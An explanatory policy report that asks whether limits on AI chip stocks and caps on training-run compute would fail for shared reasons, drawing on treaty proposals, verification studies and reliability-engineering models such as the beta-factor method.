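# Whether limits on AI chip stocks and caps on training runs fail independently

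## Chip stock ceilings and training-run caps

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, depend on very large amounts of computing. Some researchers think such systems could cause a catastrophe and want governments to restrain AI by restricting that computing. Governments could limit how much AI hardware a state, a company or the world may hold, and how much computation anyone may use to train a single model. An agreement with both limits looks safer than an agreement with one, since a cheat would face two barriers. How much safer depends on whether the barriers fail for different reasons. If one bribed inspector or one lost shipment of chips defeats both, the second barrier adds little. Hardly anyone has studied this pair of controls directly, so the evidence has to come from treaty proposals, studies of how inspectors could check compliance, and reliability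 engineering, the study of how safety systems break down.

### Counting computation

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that people use "compute" to mean both the hardware that runs an AI system and the number of calculations that go into training one. This double meaning causes a good deal of confusion about these proposals. A stock ceiling limits the hardware, while a run cap limits the calculations.

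A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions on numbers with fractional parts. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, usually abbreviated FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOP.

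Chips differ in speed, so negotiators also need a common unit for hardware, usually the H100-equivalent, named after a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition, 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip with twice that speed counts as two. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect real training, but Scher and colleagues accept this because they think raw speed matters more. Chips also run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that each short calculation should count as only a fraction of a full one. To prevent this, the draft agreement counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

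Frontier training takes thousands of chips. The FLOP in a run equals the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the developer manages to use, times the duration in seconds. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed, and 50 percent use, which halves it, so each chip does about 990 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, one chip would need about 3,200 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and finishing in 100 days would take about 11,700 chips. These figures are illustrative, calculated from the rated speed rather than measured in an actual run. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together and join them with fast links.

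This demand for hardware makes compute attractive to regulators. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, and notes that large clusters are physical and so easier for inspectors to find than data or algorithms.

### The two controls and three rules that resemble them

A stock ceiling is a limit on the total AI computing hardware that a state, a company or the world may hold. A run cap is a limit on the total FLOP that may go into training one model. Because a run's total FLOP depends on both how much hardware it uses and how long it runs, an owner subject only to a stock ceiling can still reach any total by running the permitted chips for long enough. If there is only a run cap, an owner may hold enough hardware to break it almost at once. For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents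 all working on one run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours under the assumptions above.

Several other rules resemble a stock ceiling but are not one. For example, a registration threshold requires owners of clusters above a certain size to declare their chips and accept monitoring. It does not limit how many chips they can declare, so an owner with a hundred times the threshold can still comply.

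A limit on chip production would eventually limit the total stock too, because chips wear out or go out of date within several years. As a made-up example, if factories made one million H100-equivalents a year and each lasted five years, the world total would settle at five million. But a production limit does not control who holds the chips or how many are already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

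A limit on how fast a finished AI system runs is easy to mistake for a limit on cluster size, because hardware speed is also measured in FLOP per second. The limit applies to each running system separately, so a company could run fifty systems at once, each under the limit, on as many chips as it could buy.

### What the proposals contain

Early proposals focused on capping training runs and disagreed widely about where to set the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals had more than one threshold. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), for example, proposed regulating development above a "danger threshold" and forbidding it above a higher "moratorium threshold", except inside a single multinational laboratory.

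Four newer proposals give figures for both training and speed. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2025), and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which sets out its limits in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. *A Narrow Path* is a plan to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, for 20 years.

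| Proposal | Run cap | Lower tier for training | Rule on hardware or speed | Stock ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP | No unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents; optional limit on yearly chip production | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | None given | 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster, as an example; production quotas; chip registry | No |
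| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibition above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second; licence above 10¹⁷ | None on total holdings |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP behind any model output | Reporting above 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a system in operation; reporting above 10¹⁸ | No |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, who class the paper's limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second as a strict limit on processing speed but don't specify what it applies to. If it applies to a single facility, the owner could run about 10,000 H100-equivalents there and build another facility. Koopmanschap and Barten also list 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict threshold for Al Ramiah and colleagues, which is firmer than the original wording. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second as figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and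 say that crossing them would "trigger higher scrutiny".

Aguirre's speed limit is the most likely to mislead. Koopmanschap and Barten list it in the same row as the limit from *A Narrow Path*, as a strict threshold in FLOP per second. But Aguirre's own wording caps "the compute rate of AI model outputs", and an appendix to *Keep the Future Human* explains that the limit applies to inference, meaning running a trained model. The limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s running one system at their full rated speed. It does not restrict how many chips anyone may own.

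The training-run caps in the table differ by up to a factor of a thousand, or a million if we include the strictest early proposal, 10²¹ FLOP. They differ partly because the proposals have different aims. Aguirre wants a hard stop before runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent powerful AI short of that unless it is quite low, and he relies on liability and licensing for those systems. Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, before AI can automate AI research. They also admit that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they argue for a low cap for that reason.

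The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, is the most detailed of the four and shows how the parts of such an agreement fit together. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, a limit slightly below what some good models of 2025 required; the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. A tighter cap of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them, so the drafters gave up on preventing their use and aimed to prevent large modifications.

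For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The hardware rules are meant to make those training rules checkable. Within 120 days, each state would have to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to installation. At the declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips are computing (workload verification). They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic,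 and rerun work the operator had declared. If these methods gave too little assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Other articles restrict research into better training methods.

The agreement does not limit how many chips a member state may hold. A member could own ten million H100-equivalents and still comply, as long as the chips were kept in declared facilities and used for permitted work. The closest it comes to a stock ceiling is a clause allowing the coalition's leaders to limit yearly chip production, so that no state can stockpile enough to break out quickly. States outside the coalition would face something close to a ceiling of zero because members would refuse by default to sell them AI chips, but this would be an export control, not a limit those states had accepted.

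None of the four proposals clearly contains a true stock ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues would restrict supply through production quotas and export controls. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the other two rely on registers of chip locations and reports of compute use, and Aguirre's also relies on tracking production. Of the eight proposals and verification studies Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues include production caps. The pairing of a stock ceiling with a run cap is therefore largely assembled from parts of these proposals. The run cap comes from them more or less as written, while the ceiling goes a step beyond their registers and production limits.

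Neither control is in force anywhere as of December 2026. When Scher and colleagues (2026) published their proposed agreement in conference proceedings in July, they wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist. Laws that use compute thresholds, such as the European Union's AI Act, impose duties on large models but do not ban them for their size. The American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was probably the closest any government has come to a stock ceiling. It required an export licence for advanced chips worldwide, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, and sorted countries into tiers. The think tank CSIS (2025) described the aim as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule placed at 10²⁶ FLOP. The US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind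 the rule and not enforce it. Even if enforced, the rule would have limited other countries' chip imports but not the size of the American stock.

### Why use more than one control

Engineers call the use of several barriers against the same accident defence in depth. A nuclear reactor keeps its radioactive material inside sealed fuel rods, inside a steel vessel, inside a concrete building, so that a crack in one does not release it. Suppose each of two barriers fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together one time in a hundred. But if whatever causes one to fail always causes the other to fail too, the second barrier adds no protection, and both fail together one time in ten.

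The proposers do recommend several controls at once, but mostly not as backups for one another. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their hardware restrictions, chip tracing and legal rules to the legs of a tripod, and warn that the system is liable to collapse if any one fails. This is nearly the opposite of defence in depth, as used in a reactor, where the remaining barriers hold when one fails. Because a tripod needs all its legs, one with three doubtful legs is less reliable than any of them. Aguirre's plan has more real layering. It backs legal limits with locks built into the chips, which could block connections to unapproved chips or disable a chip once a licensed amount of computation runs out, so a company willing to break the law would still have to defeat the locks.

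Scher and colleagues combine their rules so that each covers what another misses. Sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run would be impractically slow on small, undeclared clusters. Declared chips could do the same run in hours or days, so the proposal relies on workload verification for those. Because the two rules apply to different chips, an evader needs to get past only one of them, either by hiding a large cluster from the register or by deceiving the inspectors at a declared site.

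A true stock ceiling would also limit declared chips, and the drafters came close to arguing for one. They raise the objection that leaving chips in existence makes breakout time (how long an actor needs to complete a prohibited run after deciding to break the rules) too short. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips and monitor them so that people could continue using existing AI systems, and they rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

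## Defining failure and listing the ways to evade the controls

We must define failure before we can judge whether two controls fail for different reasons. Here, failure means that someone trains a model above an agreed danger level without permission.

Defining failure as any broken rule would include harmless breaches and miss some dangerous training, although it may seem easier because inspectors can count breaches. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a university with twenty H100s in an undeclared basement breaks a rule, and so does a state that updates its chip register a week late, even if neither has trained anything dangerous. A developer with a better training method could stay under the run cap, file every form, and still produce the kind of model the drafters fear.

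Counting breaches also makes adding a second control look harmful. In the earlier example of two independent controls that each fail one time in ten, the chance that at least one fails is 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single control. The 1 percent chance that both fail is the relevant figure only if an evader has to defeat both controls to train the model, which isn't the case on most of the routes described below.

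The draft nearly merges the two definitions by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption is sensible for enforcers, who cannot wait to see what a model will do, but it would mislead anyone estimating risk. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they settled on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

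The definition refers to training rather than use because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Governments would also have to police how people run it, which Scher and colleagues expect to need more invasive measures. "Without permission" means without permission for the capability, even if the run itself was authorised. The draft lets its technical body authorise runs above the cap for purposes such as self-driving vehicles or medicine. If one of those runs unexpectedly produced a general model above the danger level, the event would still have happened. No government has yet agreed on a danger level, and an agreement would need tests to define one.

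### How long a prohibited run takes

A control that cannot block a run may still slow it enough for someone to step in. Rearranging the earlier formula for the size of a run gives the time it takes:

t = C / (N × p × u)

C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip, and u is the share of that speed in use. The table below uses round, illustrative values of p = 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers, and u = 0.4. The two run sizes are the lowest and highest caps in the four newer proposals.

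| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues get two years for the top left entry instead of five because of their faster assumptions. Either way, the calculation assumes that all the chips work on one run and lose no time to slow connections or breakdowns. It also covers only the final run. A real project needs experiments and data and would probably have some failed attempts, so breakout time would usually be longer than the table shows. But an evader could do some of this work in advance, such as writing code and collecting data, which take few chips.

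Solving the formula for N gives the stock ceiling needed to prevent a run from finishing within a chosen time: N = C / (t × p × u). For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and a limit of one year, the ceiling is about 80 chips, or 32 under the faster assumptions of Scher and colleagues. Eighty H100s fill ten eight-chip servers, while the world has some 20 million frontier AI chips. No country that wanted to keep using AI could accept a national limit that low.

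For a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 79,000 chips, which is a conceivable national limit. So a stock ceiling could physically back up a high run cap but hardly a low one. This is a problem because the argument for a low cap is that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous.

### Five routes to a prohibited model

An adaptive evader, meaning one who studies the controls and picks the most promising way round them, has five routes to choose from.

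| Route | What has to fail | What still stands | Can it stop the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Undeclared chips | Chip register, and with it the stock ceiling | Run cap, which inspectors check only on declared chips | No |
| B. Hidden run on declared chips | Workload verification, and with it the run cap | Stock ceiling | Only a tiny one; otherwise it slows the run |
| C. Run divided so that no part crosses a threshold | Inspectors' ability to add up the parts | Stock ceiling, if it counts small holdings | Only a tiny one; otherwise it slows the run |
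| D. Permitted run that reaches the prohibited capability | Neither control; the cap is simply too high | Both | No |
| E. Open withdrawal | Both, through one decision | The physical size of the stock | Only a tiny one; otherwise it slows the run |

**Undeclared chips.** An actor who takes route A owns more chips than the register shows. The run cap still applies in law, but inspectors enforce it by checking what declared chips are doing, and the prohibited run is on undeclared ones. The outcome depends on how many chips an actor can hide. Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together under inspection. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* (2026), one of the people behind the scenario gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing.

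That is a judgement about a future world. Applied to today's stock, and treating every chip as an H100, it would mean about 100,000 chips. If they were all in one place, they could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, or one of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days. Sixteen hidden chips would be a far smaller worry. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so old, untracked chips do not become safe just because newer, tracked ones outnumber them.

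On route B, the owner respects the stock ceiling but hides a training run on declared chips by lying about what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to be using $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. If the company is actually training a model above the cap and inspectors believe its claim, the run cap has failed and only the stock ceiling still limits the company.

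A ceiling of 10,000 chips would allow a prohibited run every three days, or about 126 a year, while a ceiling of 1,000 would allow about 12 a year. A realistic ceiling therefore limits the number and speed of violations on this route but doesn't prevent them. Reducing the number helps little if one dangerous model is enough to cause the harm. Slowing each run helps more, provided inspectors can use the extra time to notice the run and stop it. The ceiling would have to be below about 960 chips if they needed 30 days to do this, or about 2,070 if they needed 14.

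A ceiling also makes the inspectors' job easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips have done and inspectors check the record, for instance by rerunning some of the work. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

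Under the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. To rule out such a run over a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.2 percent of all chip-hours if they were watching 10,000 chips, and 99.992 percent if they were watching a million. This may be the best argument for a ceiling on route B, but the ceiling makes workload verification less likely to fail and does little once verification has failed. The two controls are therefore not independent, although the dependence is helpful.

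Route C divides a training run among many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to money launderers splitting deposits to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Under the numbers used here, a hundred sites with 16 chips each could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, with no site doing more than 10²². This estimate ignores the slow connections between sites, which could add a lot of time.

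The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids splitting a training run across sites to evade the cap, since it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster and applies the cap to the whole run. But such a split is hard to detect because no single site looks suspicious. A stock ceiling that counted every chip would cover these small holdings, which a registration threshold does not. However, 1,600 chips would fit under almost any ceiling a large state might accept.

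**A permitted run produces a dangerous model.** On route D, a developer obeys both the stock ceiling and the training cap, but the model turns out to be above the danger level. The negotiators may have set the cap too high, or training methods may have improved so that the same FLOP yields more capability. Adding a stock ceiling to the cap doesn't prevent this, because neither control measures capability.

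The draft guards against this with a different kind of measure. Besides restricting research, it lets the technical body ask for copies of a model during any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. The body's director can also lower the thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the leading states approve it.

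Route E is **open withdrawal**, in which a state announces that it is leaving or just stops complying. This is the clearest common cause of failure on the list because one decision removes both controls. Better detection doesn't help, because the state isn't hiding anything.

A limit on chip stocks still slows a state after it withdraws from the agreement, while a cap on training runs does not. The state starts with only the chips it was allowed to hold, plus whatever it can make or seize, and halving that stock doubles the time a run takes. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take seven hours with 100,000 chips and about a month with 1,000, which is how long other governments would have to respond.

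Scher and colleagues would require a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to hand over or destroy its large clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. A state that leaves to train a prohibited model has little reason to cooperate. The drafters acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. The remaining options are pressure from other states and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

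Withdrawal may also be one of the likelier routes. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* estimates a chance of about 50 percent that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. It puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the agreement, or being on course to, at around 20 percent. These are personal estimates about one scenario, and "degrade" covers much more than open withdrawal. Even so, an assessment that looked only at secret cheating would leave out what may be the larger danger.

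### Comparison with an existing taxonomy

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement problem into three parts and define success for each. Preventing escape from the control regime succeeds if no monitored facility violates the agreement. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition succeeds if all new chips above the threshold enter monitored facilities. Detecting hidden capacity succeeds if inspectors find all existing chips above the threshold and bring them under monitoring.

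Route B is escape from monitoring. The other two sub-problems both fall under route A and differ in when the chips were made. If inspectors track every new chip, nobody can add to a hidden stock, so inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Any stock they missed would shrink as its chips wore out. If tracking fails, they would have to keep searching indefinitely.

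The divided run has no category of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten cover it in principle, because they require monitoring of every combination of chips that exceeds the threshold, but inspectors have to know which scattered chips are working together. Physical boundaries can also be unclear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking AI data centres for hidden rooms, where an owner could keep undeclared chips inside a declared building.

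The remaining two routes, a permitted run that proves dangerous and open withdrawal, fall outside the taxonomy. Koopmanschap and Barten take the compute threshold as given and ask whether inspectors can enforce it, so they don't count a dangerous but permitted run as a violation. They do discuss the need to lower the threshold as training methods improve, and they conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part to fail. Open withdrawal is mostly a question of how governments should respond, and they leave responses to detected violations out of scope. An agreement could therefore pass all three of their tests and still fail to prevent a dangerous model.

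If a facility escapes monitoring and inspectors cannot be sure what it is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is for the operator to cut the power to all its chips from a single point. They regard complete shutdown as reliable. That is reasonable for a company in a cooperating state, but not when the state itself has decided to race, because its government controls the switch.

They also compared eight proposals and verification studies and found that these focus more on escape (route B here) than on acquisition or hidden capacity (route A). Workload verification, however good, cannot help with route A.

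### Whether to leave existing chips in use

A ceiling of 80 chips would effectively mean dismantling the world's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues reject that option because they want to keep existing AI systems in use, and also for political reasons. The right to keep chips under supervision is a reward for joining, which a plan that destroyed all the chips could not offer. They also think monitoring is feasible, so they do not find the longer breakout time "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips". Gathering the chips at declared sites would make them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable.

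The objection is that supervision protects only while it lasts. The table shows that a large stock leaves about three days, which is not long for two rival governments to agree that a violation has happened, let alone act on it. Scher and colleagues concede that their balance may not be the best one. Their optional limit on yearly chip production would partly answer the objection by slowing the growth of the stock, but it would not affect chips that already exist.

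The time available to catch and respond to a violation shrinks as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, during which computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After one year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Detection and response together have to fit within that time. An inspection system that took ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

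Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario and describe a research programme catching up with a rival, which takes much longer than a single training run. The mechanism is still plausible. A stock ceiling that held computing power constant would remove the cause of the shrinkage in Gan's model, but a run cap would not.

Plan A instead lets the chip stock grow during the agreement. It favours making AI more capable by adding chips, which governments can guard, over improving algorithms, which leak to covert projects. It calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because, if the agreement broke down, a race would use them all at once. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such a race could be much faster and more dangerous than if the agreement had never existed.

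How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Forethought reasons that if extinction was already 99 percent likely, extra speed can hardly make things worse. But if the risk was only 10 percent because a shortage of computing power would have kept AI from improving itself explosively, the accumulated chips end that shortage and raise the risk.

Plan A proposes putting new American chips in Mongolia and new Chinese chips in Canada. Each country's chips would be close to its rival and too exposed to defend, so the owner would destroy them on leaving the agreement to keep the rival from seizing them. Both sides would then fall back on a smaller reserve agreed in advance. That reserve would limit chip stocks once the agreement collapsed, when a cap on training runs would no longer have any effect. But it would limit the race only if both countries actually destroyed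 their chips just after they had stopped trusting each other.

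## Measuring how far two controls fail together

The five routes show what has to go wrong before someone can train a prohibited model, but not how likely two controls are to fail together. That likelihood depends on more than how often each control fails. Reliability engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear power plants. Much of their work applies to AI agreements, but someone may deliberately try to defeat an agreement's controls, whereas equipment in a power plant normally fails by accident.

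### Independence and its limits

The chance that two controls both fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first already has:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The failures are independent if the failure of one leaves the chance of the other unchanged. The formula then becomes:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

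Suppose that over some period a chip register has a 30 percent chance of failing and workload verification has a 10 percent chance. These figures are illustrative, as are all the failure rates for AI controls below, because nobody has measured any. If the failures are independent, the chance that both controls fail is 3 percent. Otherwise it could be anything from zero to 10 percent. It can't exceed 10 percent, the chance that workload verification fails at all, and it reaches that limit if workload verification fails only when the register has failed too. It could drop to zero if every gap in the register made inspectors suspicious enough to catch every hidden run at the declared sites.

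*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI systems that write, defend and test software, proposes measuring dependence by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means they coincide more often than independence predicts. In the example above, the ratio could be as high as 3.3.

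Two controls can have a ratio above 1 even if they are run separately. In a hypothetical agreement, half the countries are open and half are secretive. Each control fails 5 percent of the time in the open countries and 35 percent in the secretive ones, an average of 20 percent. Within any one country, the failures are independent. Both controls then fail together 0.25 percent of the time in open countries and 12.25 percent in secretive ones, an average of 6.25 percent. Multiplying the two overall averages gives 4 percent. The 2.25-point difference is the covariance of the two failure rates across countries, and it arises entirely because the same countries are hard for both controls.

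Ghanem takes this reasoning from a 1985 paper by Eckhardt and Lee and concludes that controls run by separate organisations do not necessarily fail independently. In an AI agreement, a second inspectorate with its own staff and budget would remove some shared weaknesses, but it would still have to work in the same secretive countries.

### Common causes and cascades

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides on reliability by Rausand and Lundteigen, distinguishes two ways failures become linked. With a common cause, one event or weakness directly disables several controls. In a cascade, one control fails and causes the next to fail.

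They also divide a common cause into a root cause, which is what went wrong, and a coupling factor, which exposes both controls to it. Typical coupling factors are shared staff, software, procedures or location. If one official signs off both the chip counts and the workload records and takes a bribe, the bribe is the root cause and the shared official is the coupling factor. Governments could try to prevent bribery, or they could give the two jobs to different people. Separating the jobs doesn't make either person more honest, but an evader who needs both signatures then has to corrupt two people.

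Splitting the jobs would not prevent a cascade such as route A, where inspectors never check a cluster because the register has missed it. For that cluster, the chance that workload verification fails if the register fails is close to 100 percent, so the chance that both fail is about the same as the chance that the register fails. To break this link, inspectors would need a way to find training runs without relying on the register, such as tip-offs from staff.

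The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant involved both kinds of link. It began with a magnitude 9.0 earthquake on 11 March 2011, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. The earthquake set off a tsunami, which flooded emergency diesel generators, battery rooms and electrical switchgear that the owner had not protected against flooding. Having several generators helps when one breaks down but does little against a flood that reaches them all, so another generator on the same low ground would have added almost nothing. The flood was the root cause and the location was the coupling factor. In the cascade that followed, the plant lost power and then its cooling, and the operators of reactors 1 to 4 had to work in the dark with almost no instruments. One generator at reactor 6 kept running and supplied reactors 5 and 6.

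Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima plant, and the Japanese regulators knew that a large tsunami could hit it. The Japan Times (2015) reported the IAEA's finding that the plant had weaknesses which nobody had fully evaluated with a probabilistic safety assessment, the standard method for estimating such risks. A calculation that leaves out the flood understates the risk, however carefully engineers do the rest. According to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary of the agency's findings, the lesson was to make the layers of defence independent and diverse enough that one hazard does not challenge them all.

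Diversity among safeguards has prevented at least one disaster. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up disabled two more, which left only a simple low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion. Counting the four mechanisms as independent barriers would have badly overestimated the protection, because a single accident removed three of them.

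### The beta-factor model

Engineers can rarely list every shared cause, so they often estimate the combined effect of those they have missed. The most common method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each control's failures into two groups. A share β (beta) have causes that disable both controls, and the rest affect only the one. If each control fails with probability q, then:

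P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the chance of a common failure, and the second is the chance that both controls happen to fail separately. The sum is approximate because it ignores a small overlap between the two.

| Share of common failures (β) | Both fail, if q = 0.2 | Both fail, if q = 0.1 | Both fail, if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.018 | 0.0011 |
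| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.053 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If two controls each fail 20 percent of the time and share half their causes of failure (β = 0.5), both fail together 11 percent of the time. Cutting β to 0.1 lowers this to about 5 percent. Halving the failure rate of both controls, with β still at 0.5, has about the same effect. Governments with limited money might therefore do as well by making two mediocre controls more independent as by making each twice as reliable.

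This works only while dependence is high. At β = 0.1, perfect separation would lower the joint failure rate only from 5.2 to 4 percent, while halving each control's failure rate would lower it to 1.8 percent. The last column shows that dependence raises joint failure proportionally more when the controls are very reliable, because such controls seldom fail separately at the same moment and nearly all their joint failures have common causes. At q = 0.01, a β of only 0.1 makes joint failure about eleven times as likely as independence predicts, compared with 1.3 times at q = 0.2.

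For industrial equipment, engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. The answers give a β between 0.5 and 10 percent, depending on the equipment. They also report criticism that the scores look somewhat arbitrary and are not explained. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests starting with a β of 10 percent, which it describes as presumably conservative, to decide which parts of a plant need closer study.

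These values describe pumps, valves and sensors, so they are of little use for estimating β for chip registers and inspectors. There is no obvious reason why β should stay below 10 percent for two government controls that an opponent is trying to defeat. The IAEA guide also recommends modelling known dependencies explicitly and using β only for the remainder, which is more useful here. In an AI agreement, analysts would treat open withdrawal and hidden chips as separate events, each with its own probability, instead of including them in β. The guide warns that components of quite different design may contain identical parts.

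Another weakness of the model here is that Fleming devised it for identical equipment with the same failure rate. For unlike equipment, engineers sometimes use the geometric mean of the two rates. If a register fails 40 percent of the time and workload verification 10 percent, the geometric mean is 20 percent. With β at 1, the formula then gives a joint failure rate of 20 percent, which is impossible when workload verification fails only 10 percent of the time. The formula is useful for showing why dependence matters, but not for predicting how often both controls will fail.

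### What happened when researchers tested independence

Some of the clearest measurements of dependence come from software. Engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write the same program and having the versions vote on each answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

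In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

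Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 that independence would predict, based on the test statistic in the paper. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Several students across both universities made the same subtle mistakes in the same difficult places, so a shared classroom was not the explanation. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the program rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson limited their result to this one program. They did not call voting useless, but said it might protect less than the theory predicted.

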